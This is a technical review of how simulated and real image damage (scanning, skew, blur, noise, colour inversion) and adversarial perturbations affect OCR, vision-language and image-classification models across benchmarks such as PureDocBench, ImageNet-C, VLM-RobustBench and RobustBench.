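TeleOCR, a specialist parser, read clean pages best by a wide margin but lost 18 points on captured ones. Its text similarity fell from 88% to 66%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model from Google, lost about 4 points and finished first. Claude Opus 5 lost 10 points on simulated captures and 8 on real ones.

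Gemini-3.1-Pro scored almost 2 points higher on captured pages than on clean ones. Damage can't add information about the text, so some of the difference between page versions must have other causes, perhaps outputs that break off early or use the wrong format. The averages over 58 models are much less sensitive to such problems than any single model's scores.

Some of the captured pages were probably too hard to read to be a fair test. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* describes an audit in which two people examined 492 long pages at original resolution with zoom. For 83 captured images, 5.6% of the total, they could not reliably check the text against the correct transcription, although the clean and simulated versions were readable. Most of these were long pages that had to fit into one photograph. Dropping them raised the captured scores of 51 models by 2.32 points on average,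 about a fifth of the mean loss from real capture, and hardly changed the ranking. Illegibility may account for less of the loss than this, because long pages may be harder to parse even when clean.

### Which defects cost the most

An average over mixed damage doesn't reveal which defect did the harm. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, tried to separate the causes by recreating one benchmark five times. They took all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench, an established document-parsing benchmark, and produced each page under five physical conditions:

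- Scanning, including stapled, slanted and bound sheets.
- Warping, which covers folded, rolled, crumpled and curled paper.
- Screen photography, with five kinds of display from office monitors to phones.
- Illumination, including low light, shadow, coloured light, flash and a view through transparent material.
- Skew, meaning photographs from an angle, some of them extreme.

They printed the pages at 1,200 dots per inch so that printing would add little damage, and used phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO for everything except the scans. The correct answers come from the original benchmark, and the scoring closely resembles PureDocBench's.

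| System | Scanning | Warping | Screen | Illumination | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.1 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

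Skew lowered scores more than any other condition for most specialized document-reading systems. PP-StructureV3, which chains together separate tools for layout and reading, saw its table score fall from 79 on scans to 25 on skewed pages. Cui and colleagues attribute its poor performance on skewed pages to layout rules that fail at steep angles. Gemini-3 Pro's scores under the five conditions differ by less than a point.

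The skewed pages appear to have been readable, since the later of the two PaddleOCR versions scored 15 points higher on them than the earlier one. Both versions have about 0.9 billion parameters, very few by current standards, and Cui and colleagues suggest that training on varied defects may matter more than size. They work at Baidu, which makes PaddleOCR, so they could have prepared their own model for the kind of damage they were testing.

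Their results do not match their claim that general models lose more table structure than PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 when paper warps. From scans to warped pages, PaddleOCR's table score fell by 3.5 points and Gemini-3 Pro's by 0.2, while Qwen's rose by 0.8. PaddleOCR still had the highest table score on both.

Because the pages stay the same while the condition changes, differences in score can be attributed to the condition, but the effects of individual defects are harder to separate. A photograph of a warped page also has the phone's blur and noise, and each condition's score averages over five kinds of defect. The results also have no column for the undamaged pages, so the scans are the closest thing to a baseline. They are a poor one for some models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored lower on scans than under any of the other four conditions.

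In *CC-OCR v2*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) approached attribution by collecting 7,093 tasks on document images and labelling each for ten factors. Many of the tasks came from public collections and some from commercial document processing. Four of the factors are image quality, lighting and screen effects, capture method, and interference such as stamps and watermarks. Others describe the document itself, including its language, layout and lettering.

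One study tested 17 models and broke the results down by factor for six of the leading ones. Most of those six did worse on blurred and low-resolution images than on clear ones. Shadows and other lighting problems also had a noticeable effect. Whether an image was a photograph, a scan or a screenshot mattered less. Models with similar overall scores had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did notably worse on smeared or stamped text.

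This evidence is weaker than a matched comparison because CC-OCR v2 has no clean copy of each damaged page. A low score on blurred images may therefore partly reflect the documents' content. Peng and colleagues recognise this and describe estimating each factor's contribution while controlling for the others, but they plot average scores for each category. Clear images make up 91.5% of the collection, leaving only about 600 with any quality problem. The benchmark's strength is that much of its damage occurred naturally rather than being chosen and simulated.

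The kind of document can affect a model's score more than damage does. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 94.7 on scans of OmniDocBench pages but 64.5 on clean PureDocBench pages. Because the benchmarks use different documents, the gap between these scores doesn't measure the effect of damage, and comparing drops in score across benchmarks is risky.

### Simulated scans that cost far less than real ones

Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026), in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, describe a simulation that did not come close to predicting the loss in accuracy. They had entered DocSem, a competition in which a program must find a numerical answer in a document and identify the block of text that supports it. A response counts as correct only if both the number and the block are right.

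Their system scored 85.3% on the organisers' validation documents, which were clean PDFs. On the final test it scored 13.58% and came 149th out of 163 teams. The test documents were low-resolution scans with "TESTING COPY" stamped diagonally across each page, and the researchers had not looked at them closely enough before designing the system.

They then ran a controlled experiment in which they turned the validation documents into greyscale images at 72 dots per inch, compressed them, and added the same stamp and a running header. They ran their pipeline with a 72-billion-parameter model on both the original and altered documents, reading the pages either with Tesseract, a widely used text-recognition program, or with a vision-language model that transcribed each page.

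| Documents and reader | Answer and evidence right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean validation documents | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Simulated scans, Tesseract | 0% | 24.4% |
| Simulated scans, vision-language model | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Real test scans, Tesseract | 0.29% | 2.54% |
| Real test scans, vision-language model | 13.58% | 17.57% |

The simulated scans lowered the vision-language model's score by about 7 points, whereas its score on the real scans was 69 points below its score on clean documents. The simulation reproduced Tesseract's failure well. Tesseract garbled the labels of the text blocks, turning "b06:" into "0%:", so the system could never name the right evidence.

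Scan quality doesn't account for the whole gap. The real test documents ran to eight pages and had about four times as many blocks as the validation documents. Their block labels were arbitrary strings, while the validation labels followed a pattern that a vision-language model could restore from context. The QR-code transformer got the same kind of advantage from the predictable endings of web addresses. Measuring the simulation's error fairly would require clean copies of the test documents or real scans of the validation documents.

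The simulated scans seem to have been too mild. Bondarenko and Nikitin measured the share of common words in Tesseract's output. The median was 0.349 on the clean documents, 0.237 on the simulated scans and 0.153 on the real ones. By this measure, the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from clean documents to real scans. The winning team scored 85% on the same test scans, so the scans must have contained enough information for most of the answers.

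### Why realistic tests have no known end point

At an inversion rate of 0.5, the damaged image has the same distribution whatever the original showed. With realistic operations at ordinary settings, the distribution still depends on the original, for reasons that vary by operation.

In the Kanungo model, the damage depends on the image. Suppose that in an image of a 3, every pixel next to an edge flips with probability 0.5 and no other pixel flips. Those pixels become random, but they still trace the outline of the 3, so the digit remains easy to read. The image loses all information only if $\eta$ also rises to 0.5, but the model then reduces to uniform inversion and no longer describes printer damage.

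Rotation and perspective mostly rearrange information. A reader who knows the angle can undo them, losing only a little detail and whatever fell outside the frame. Blur and low resolution destroy information, but how much depends on the size of the text. Averaging over 11 pixels barely affects letters 60 pixels tall but can make letters 8 pixels tall illegible. The long pages in PureDocBench failed because their text became too small. If a tall page is shrunk to 256 pixels wide, each character in an 80-character line is only about three pixels wide. The same phone and settings would have produced a readable picture of a short page.

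A severity number doesn't measure how much information remains on a page, because the designers choose its scale. In PureDocBench's generator, the highest setting, 1.0, means a rotation of 4° or JPEG quality 30, and neither comes close to erasing a page of ordinary text. Photographs of real pages have no numerical setting. *Q-Doc* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 4,260 phone photographs of 30 documents, and people graded the severity of each defect as good, middle or poor. These grades describe how bad a defect looked, not how much information remained.

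Designers also tend to remove the images that would reveal an end point. Cui and colleagues ran several strong models on their photographs and flagged those on which all the models failed badly. People then inspected these and retook any that were illegible. This is sensible, because an unreadable page has no fair answer, but it means the designers set the upper limit of the damage, rather than the physics of cameras.

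Chance level is also hard to define for document parsing. A digit classifier that guesses at random scores 10%, but a transcription has no fixed list of possible answers. A model that invents a plausible invoice earns some credit, because its output will share characters and perhaps a table layout with the real one. Chance level therefore has to be measured by giving models a blank page, much like the no-image baseline for multiple-choice questions.

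Scores in these tests stay far above what looks like guessing. On PureDocBench's captured pages, 57 of the 58 models scored above 37. The exception, OpenOCR, scored 25.7, but it scored only 32.7 on clean pages because it gets no credit for tables. Models also seem to have earned partial credit on the 83 images that the auditors couldn't check. If every page counts equally, Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged about 49 on those images, based on how its score changes when they are dropped. The lowest score in Real5-OmniDocBench is PP-StructureV3's 38.0 on photographs of skewed pages, on which PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 92.7.

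## What each kind of test reveals, and whether one predicts the other

Random inversion and realistic distortion test different abilities. Random inversion leaves every pixel in place but makes it less reliable, so a model does well if it pools weak evidence from many pixels. Skew, blur and shadow leave most pixels individually reliable but move them or change their brightness together. A model handles these distortions well if its answer doesn't depend on position, scale, sharpness or lighting.

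A model can do very well on random corruption and very badly on realistic distortion, or the reverse. The ideal observer that knows ten digit patterns exactly is right more than 99.9% of the time at an inversion rate of 0.3. But if we slide a clean 3 a few pixels diagonally, most of its stroke, only two or three pixels wide, misses the stored pattern, and the observer may well choose another digit. The small convolutional network of Tsybina and colleagues fell to chance under light noise but would probably cope with small shifts, as convolutional networks usually do.

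### The case for each test

The main advantage of random inversion is that an image is known to carry no information at an inversion rate of 0.5. Below that rate, a tester can compare a model's accuracy with calculated limits. The test also takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, since two laboratories that use the same random seed get the same images. Memorising the damaged images doesn't help a model, because the noise is new on every pass, and nobody has to decide which defects matter most.

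Almost nobody needs to read randomly inverted images, but lower accuracy on skewed pages matters to anyone who photographs receipts. A noise test would probably not have revealed PP-StructureV3's weakness on skewed pages. Realistic tests also show developers what to fix, although nobody can say how much of a low score is due to information lost in the distortion.

### ImageNet-C, a compromise from 2019

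ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet photographs, tries to get some of both. Software applies the damage, so the test is cheap and repeatable, but most of the damage imitates a real cause. There are 15 types in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot (from the random arrival of light) and impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
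- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Some types are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. For one type of corruption, let $m_s$ be the model's error rate at severity $s$ and $a_s$ AlexNet's. The model's corruption error for that type is

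$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{m_1+m_2+m_3+m_4+m_5}{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+a_5}$$

and mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%. Its error rate on clean photographs was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lead over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted images. To measure this effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. By that measure, the networks between AlexNet and ResNet had made almost no progress.

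Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions, because the aim was to measure how models handle unfamiliar corruptions. It is now hard to guarantee that a model hasn't seen them in training, so Li and colleagues made the distortions in LAION-C deliberately artificial.

The 2026 benchmarks discussed below mainly keep ImageNet-C's method of applying each type of damage at several severities. In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues reused many of the damage types but reset the severities, so "high" there doesn't match any level of ImageNet-C. They also replaced AlexNet as the baseline for mCE with the weakest model they tested, Gemma-3-12B. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE was 62.9%, almost the same as the ratio of its clean error to Gemma's (9.3% to 14.7%, or 63%). In this case mCE adds almost nothing to clean accuracy, because most of the damage was too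 mild to change the comparison.

### VLM-RobustBench: noise, geometry and colour

VLM-RobustBench tests 49 kinds of image damage. Forty-two come in low, mid and high severities and seven are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine open models from four families, using 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Accuracy fell far more on MMBench, where answers depend more on the picture. The figures here are for MMBench unless stated otherwise.

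Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the low-severity settings lowered accuracy by one point or less. The large losses came from a few kinds of damage that move or resample pixels. At high severity, "upsampling" lowered every model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points, elastic stretching by 23 to 29, and zoom blur by 9 to 16. Heavy JPEG compression (quality 20 out of 100) reduced accuracy by less than one point in the Qwen and InternVL families.

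The accuracy loss from upsampling is hard to interpret. The benchmark's settings list upsampling as enlargement by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, which alone removes no information. Either the models handle enlarged pictures badly, or the processing also discards information, for example by cropping the picture back to its original size. Cropping after a sixfold enlargement would remove about 97% of the scene, which would make a loss of 34 points unsurprising.

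Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and tolerate noise well. But most of the noise was weak. The strongest Gaussian setting has a standard deviation of 0.10, which would invert almost no pixels after thresholding. The strongest salt-and-pepper setting sets 8% of pixels to black or white, which on a black-and-white image equals an inversion rate of 0.04. Shot noise was much heavier. If its setting is the number of photons at full brightness, as is usual, the noise in white areas has a standard deviation of about 0.45 at high severity. It lowered the four families' scores by 5 to 13 points on average.

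Two of the on-off changes were among the most harmful. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 high-severity corruptions caused, and inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1. Neither change destroys any information, because a second flip undoes the first and colour inversion is the $p = 1$ end of the inversion scale.

Some of these losses may come from the scoring. A red car becomes cyan when its colours are inverted, and a cup on the left moves to the right when a picture is mirrored, but the benchmark still uses the original answers. Turning the pictures grey lowered scores by only 3.2 points, so questions about colour probably explain less than half of the loss from inversion. The rest suggests that the models rely on pictures having their usual light and dark areas.

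### Why visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty

Low-severity glass blur, which jumbles pixels within small neighbourhoods and smooths the result, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, although it looks mild. Cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered accuracy by a few points at most. Glass blur also became less harmful as its setting rose. In the InternVL family, accuracy fell by 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1 points at low, mid and high severity. The listed setting controls the width of the blur, so heavier smoothing probably hid the jumbled pixels.

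Saxena and colleagues found that a rise in severity was followed by a smaller loss of accuracy in 30% of model-and-damage combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They say these reversals reflect true model behaviour because the damaged images are fixed. But a single question changes accuracy by 0.12 points on MMBench and 0.19 on MMMU-Pro, so where damage has little effect, one or two answers can cause a reversal. The glass blur result is too large and consistent to be explained this way.

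One might suspect that the designers had merely set their severity scales badly. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested a better scale while designing OCR-Robust, the benchmark in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* They adjusted 18 kinds of damage to the same four levels of LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network's internal responses to approximate how different two images look to people. Then they gave six models 100 questions that require reading text in an image and reasoning about it. At equal visual distance, the average share of accuracy lost was:

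| Damage | Loss relative to clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur | 45% |
| Elastic stretching | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Brightness | 6% |
| Moiré | 5% |
| Fog | 4% |
| Frost | 2% |

Even with appearance held roughly constant, the loss ranged from 2% to 46%, a gap too large to be due to chance even with only a hundred questions. Difficulty depends on whether the damage removes the details needed to answer the question. Fog changes the look of a whole page but leaves the letters legible, while coarse pixelation can merge a letter's strokes without changing the page's appearance much. Cheng and colleagues dropped pixelation from the final benchmark because it made characters unrecognisable at moderate severity.

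To get a meaningful severity scale, a tester has to specify both the task and the damage, as with random inversion at rates below 0.5.

### One answer for every blurred image

*QRNet* (Harb, Trad and Chehab, 2026) describes a network that classifies QR codes as malicious or benign from their appearance, without decoding the link. The network classified 90.5% of about 151,000 clean test images correctly. Harb and colleagues then tested it, without retraining, on the same images damaged in 27 ways.

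| Condition | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.5% | 0.968 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.20 | 90.5% | 0.968 |
| JPEG quality 30 | 90.6% | 0.968 |
| Blur radius 0.8 | 86.1% | 0.962 |
| Blur radius 1.0 | 65.4% | 0.949 |
| Blur radius 2.0 | 57.2% | 0.863 |
| Shrunk to half width and enlarged again | 57.3% | 0.927 |

At a blur radius of 2, the network classified every image as malicious. Its accuracy of 57.2% is therefore the share of malicious codes in the test set (the majority-class floor). Judged by accuracy alone, the network seems to have extracted no useful information from the images.

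The network's ROC-AUC was 0.863, however, so its scores still separated the two classes fairly well. ROC-AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malicious code a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation. Blur had pushed nearly all the scores above the fixed cut-off of 0.5. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a better cut-off would give an accuracy of about 78%.

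The blurred image probably still contains everything a standard reader needs. In a typical small code, each module is about six pixels wide at this image size. If the blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of two pixels, the centre of a lone black module surrounded by white has a brightness of 0.25, and the centre of a lone white module surrounded by black has a brightness of 0.75, so thresholding at 0.5 recovers both.

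A noise test would have revealed no problem with this network. The noise was also easy to handle, because averaging over the 36 pixels of a module reduces its standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.03.

### When the best clean model is not the most robust

Some studies from 2026 report that the model with the highest clean score loses the most accuracy when images are damaged. This can happen because a better model has more accuracy to lose. VLM-RobustBench tests two Qwen models, each in a version that answers directly and a version that reasons at length first. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning versions scored 44% and 50% on clean images, against 32% and 35% for the direct versions, but their worst losses were 19 and 23 points, against 7 and 9. Under the worst damage, all four scored between 24% and 27%, close to what the direct versions score with no image.

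The same reasoning applies to the typography test in *Reading ≠ Seeing* by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026). Its benchmark, FontBench, has four-option multiple-choice questions about the font, size, style and colour of printed text. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest clean score, 66.7%, and the largest drops, 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% throughout.

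Zhou and colleagues call this a trade-off between capability and fragility. But Qwen scored only 29% to 39% on clean images for font, size and style, where guessing gives 25%, so its scores had little room to fall. Gemini still scored about 49% after its largest drop, roughly the same as the "stable" model. The study stress-tested only three models, and results varied noticeably between runs. GPT-5.2 scored 59.9% on clean images in one run and 53.5% in another, so its apparent gain to 61.8% under mild JPEG compression may be partly random variation.

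OCR-Robust gives better evidence of a real reversal. Its final version applies five kinds of damage at three strengths to 812 questions. On the 330 questions about charts, tables and geometry diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the best clean accuracy, 78.2%, but fell to about 49% in its worst condition, keeping only 62% of its clean accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash started lower, at 71.5%, but fell only to about 62%, keeping 86%. On the other 482 questions, mostly about documents, receipts and scene text, the model with the best clean accuracy was also nearly the most robust. Clean accuracy is often a fair guide to accuracy under damage, but there are enough exceptions to justify a separate test.

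### Correlations with natural shifts

Finding out whether one test predicts another requires many models and a way to remove the effect of general ability. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They compared synthetic changes, such as noise, with natural shifts, which are unmodified photographs gathered in a different way. For example, ImageNetV2 contains new images collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual settings and from unusual angles.

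Models with higher accuracy on the standard test set almost always had higher accuracy on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 ordinary models, which gives the expected accuracy on the shifted set for any standard accuracy. They then defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ on the shifted one. (The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are converted to log-odds.) Suppose one model goes from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, and the curve predicts 70% and 80%. Their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points, although the second model is more accurate on both sets.

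Among models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ($r = 0.24$, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models). For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated more closely with robustness on newly collected photographs than robustness to other corruptions did, and adversarial robustness correlated with consistency across neighbouring video frames. But no single measure predicted robustness to every natural shift, and training on brightness changes or blur didn't help much on new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did so inconsistently.

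These results come from photographs of new scenes with no added corruption, so they don't rule out that simulated blur predicts performance on real blur. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) cite earlier work that found it does.

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros and colleagues studied what makes a set of corruptions predictive. They first measured how far 40 corruptions overlap. Let $G(a\to b)$ be the improvement on corruption $b$ that a network gains from training on corruption $a$. The overlap of corruptions 1 and 2 is

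$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \tfrac12\left(\frac{G(1\to2)}{G(2\to2)}+\frac{G(2\to1)}{G(1\to1)}\right)\right\}$$

If training on noise gives 40% as much gain on blur as training on blur does, and the reverse figure is 20%, the overlap is the average, 0.3. Grouping the corruptions by their overlaps produced six categories, five of which are easy to name: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. Gaussian noise belongs with the fine-grained artefacts.

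Across 21 models, accuracy losses to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. This is the most direct evidence on how random noise relates to skew or shadow, and it suggests that a model's loss to noise mostly doesn't predict its loss to the other two.

Laugros and colleagues generated 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each of several designs. They then correlated the models' losses on these selections with their losses on five natural shifts. The table shows two of these shifts and the average of all five. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, measures how often a model's answer changes over a sequence of tiny alterations to an image.

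| Corruptions in the test | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 3 categories, 2 each | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 6 categories, 1 each | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 6 categories, 3 each | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The first three designs all contain six corruptions, so the rise from 0.67 to 0.72 comes from covering more categories. Larger selections and balanced ones predicted better. The average fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when some categories had many more corruptions than others. With only 21 models, a correlation near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.1, so small differences between selections mean little. ImageNet-P was the best predictor of ImageNetV2 and the worst of ImageNet-R, so the ranking also depends on what the tester wants to predict.

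These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting what a model's standard accuracy predicts. A generally better model tends to lose less accuracy on both kinds of test, which raises the correlation. Random inversion uses only one corruption from one category, unlike the designs that predicted best.

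### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

VLM-RobustBench allows a rough check on current types of model. The table shows the average points lost on MMBench at high severity.

| Model family | Shot noise | Pixelation | Zoom blur | Elastic stretching | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 | 6.1 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 28.7 |
| Molmo2 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 24.7 | 33.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
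| Gemma 3 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 23.4 | 32.1 |

The two families that tolerated noise best also lost the least accuracy to pixelation and zoom blur. But noise tolerance had no clear relation to losses from the most harmful distortions. Gemma, the worst on noise, lost the least to elastic stretching, and Molmo, among the best on noise, lost the most to upsampling. Four families are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the low correlation that Laugros and colleagues found between categories.

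Even a simulation of the right defects may predict poorly, as PureDocBench's gap between simulated and real capture shows.

Testing one defect at a time is a further problem because real defects occur together. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 text-reading questions on images with two kinds of damage at once. Pixelation and snow together lowered its score by 12.7 points, although their separate losses add up to only 6.6. The loss from colour shift with snow was close to the sum of the separate losses, and some milder pairs caused a smaller loss than the sum. The test used one model and 482 questions, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but the results show why losses from single defects may not predict the loss on a real photograph.

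## Random damage and adversarial robustness benchmarks

Corruption tests report a model's average performance, while adversarial benchmarks report its worst case, so their scores aren't comparable. However, a model's errors under noise are closely related to its vulnerability to attacks. For simple models, a formula converts the error rate under noise into the size of the smallest successful attack, and an inversion test can prove that an attack will fail.

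### How RobustBench scores a model

The best-known adversarial benchmark is RobustBench, a set of public leaderboards for image classifiers. Each leaderboard fixes the test images, the distance measure and a single perturbation budget. The main one uses the small CIFAR-10 photographs and lets the adversary change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. This is an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, and changes this small are hard to see.

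A program called AutoAttack then searches for harmful changes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the four attacks that AutoAttack runs in turn. Two follow the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Another looks for the nearest image that gets a different label. The last, Square, needs no gradient and instead tries random square patches, keeping those that lower the model's confidence in the right label. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly at the start and all four attacks fail.

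RobustBench also accepts attacks that researchers design against one particular model, and it aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the scores of all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards and compares their clean accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

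| Leaderboard | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Robustness lowers accuracy on clean images. Most of these models get their robustness from adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, and all four leaders are 4 to 21 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap is due to the best ordinary models using different architectures. Compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, the average defended model was 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the leaderboard. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half the models.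 With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points.

The figures on these leaderboards are current, but the newest model dates from 2024, so they are of little use for judging recent systems. They also cover only classifiers with a fixed list of labels, not vision-language models.

### One budget is one point on a curve

Testing at a single budget has the same drawback as testing noise at a single inversion rate. Scionis and colleagues avoid it by searching for the smallest change that makes the model fail on each image. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose smallest such change is larger than that budget, so one set of searches gives the whole curve.

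They tested 30 defended models on 1,000 images each. As the $\ell_2$ budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of one ImageNet model, which had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 but only 15.5% under their own combination of attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$, the distance researchers have studied most, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than their combination.

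A model that is robust under one distance is often not robust under another. The model with the best overall $\ell_\infty$ curve on CIFAR-10 kept about 67% accuracy at 8/255, but its accuracy fell to about 8% when the adversary could make a few large changes totaling at most 12. A model trained to withstand changes to a limited number of pixels led the $\ell_0$ ranking but scored 0% at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255.

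Scionis and colleagues point out that no established benchmark covers $\ell_0$, the number of altered pixels. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for ordinary corruptions, which uses CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. A model's rank there reflects average-case performance and may differ from its rank on the adversarial leaderboards.

### Why an attack can be much smaller than noise

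The CIFAR-10 network that Song and colleagues used for their deliberately bad classifier kept 87.3% accuracy when random noise moved each colour value by up to 8 steps. An adversary with the same limit can do far more damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an adversary can often reduce classifiers with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing.

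The reason is easiest to see in a linear model. Such a model multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total passes a threshold. The images whose total equals the threshold form a flat boundary. Suppose a clean image lies at $\ell_2$ distance $d$ from this boundary.

Only movement straight towards the boundary brings the model closer to an error. An adversary puts the whole change into that direction and needs a change of size $d$. Gaussian noise spreads over all directions equally. If each pixel value receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the part of the noise that points towards the boundary is also normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The model errs when this part exceeds $d$, so its error rate under noise is

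$$\mu = \Pr[\text{noise towards the boundary} > d] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for $d$ gives the formula that Ford and colleagues use:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

In their example, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the error rate is 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise typically has a length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each), so the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. On an image with only three values, the typical length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

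The difference between the two kinds of damage therefore comes from the number of pixels. Adding pixels increases the length of a random noise vector without making it more harmful, because almost all of the extra length is in directions that don't affect the model's output.

Black-and-white images behave similarly. Suppose an observer knows exactly what one 3 and one 7 look like, and the two patterns differ in 100 pixels. At an inversion rate of 0.4, random noise changes about 314 pixels, but the observer still gets 98% right. About 274 of those inversions have no effect because they fall on pixels where the patterns agree. An adversary can fool the observer every time by inverting 51 of the 100 differing pixels. No classifier could do much better against this adversary, since 50 inversions can turn either digit into the same halfway image, and any label for that image is wrong for one of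 the two digits.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

Neural networks aren't linear, so the formula need not hold for them. Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training, some trained on noisy images and one trained on attacked images. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. The network trained on attacked images deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its accuracy under noise.

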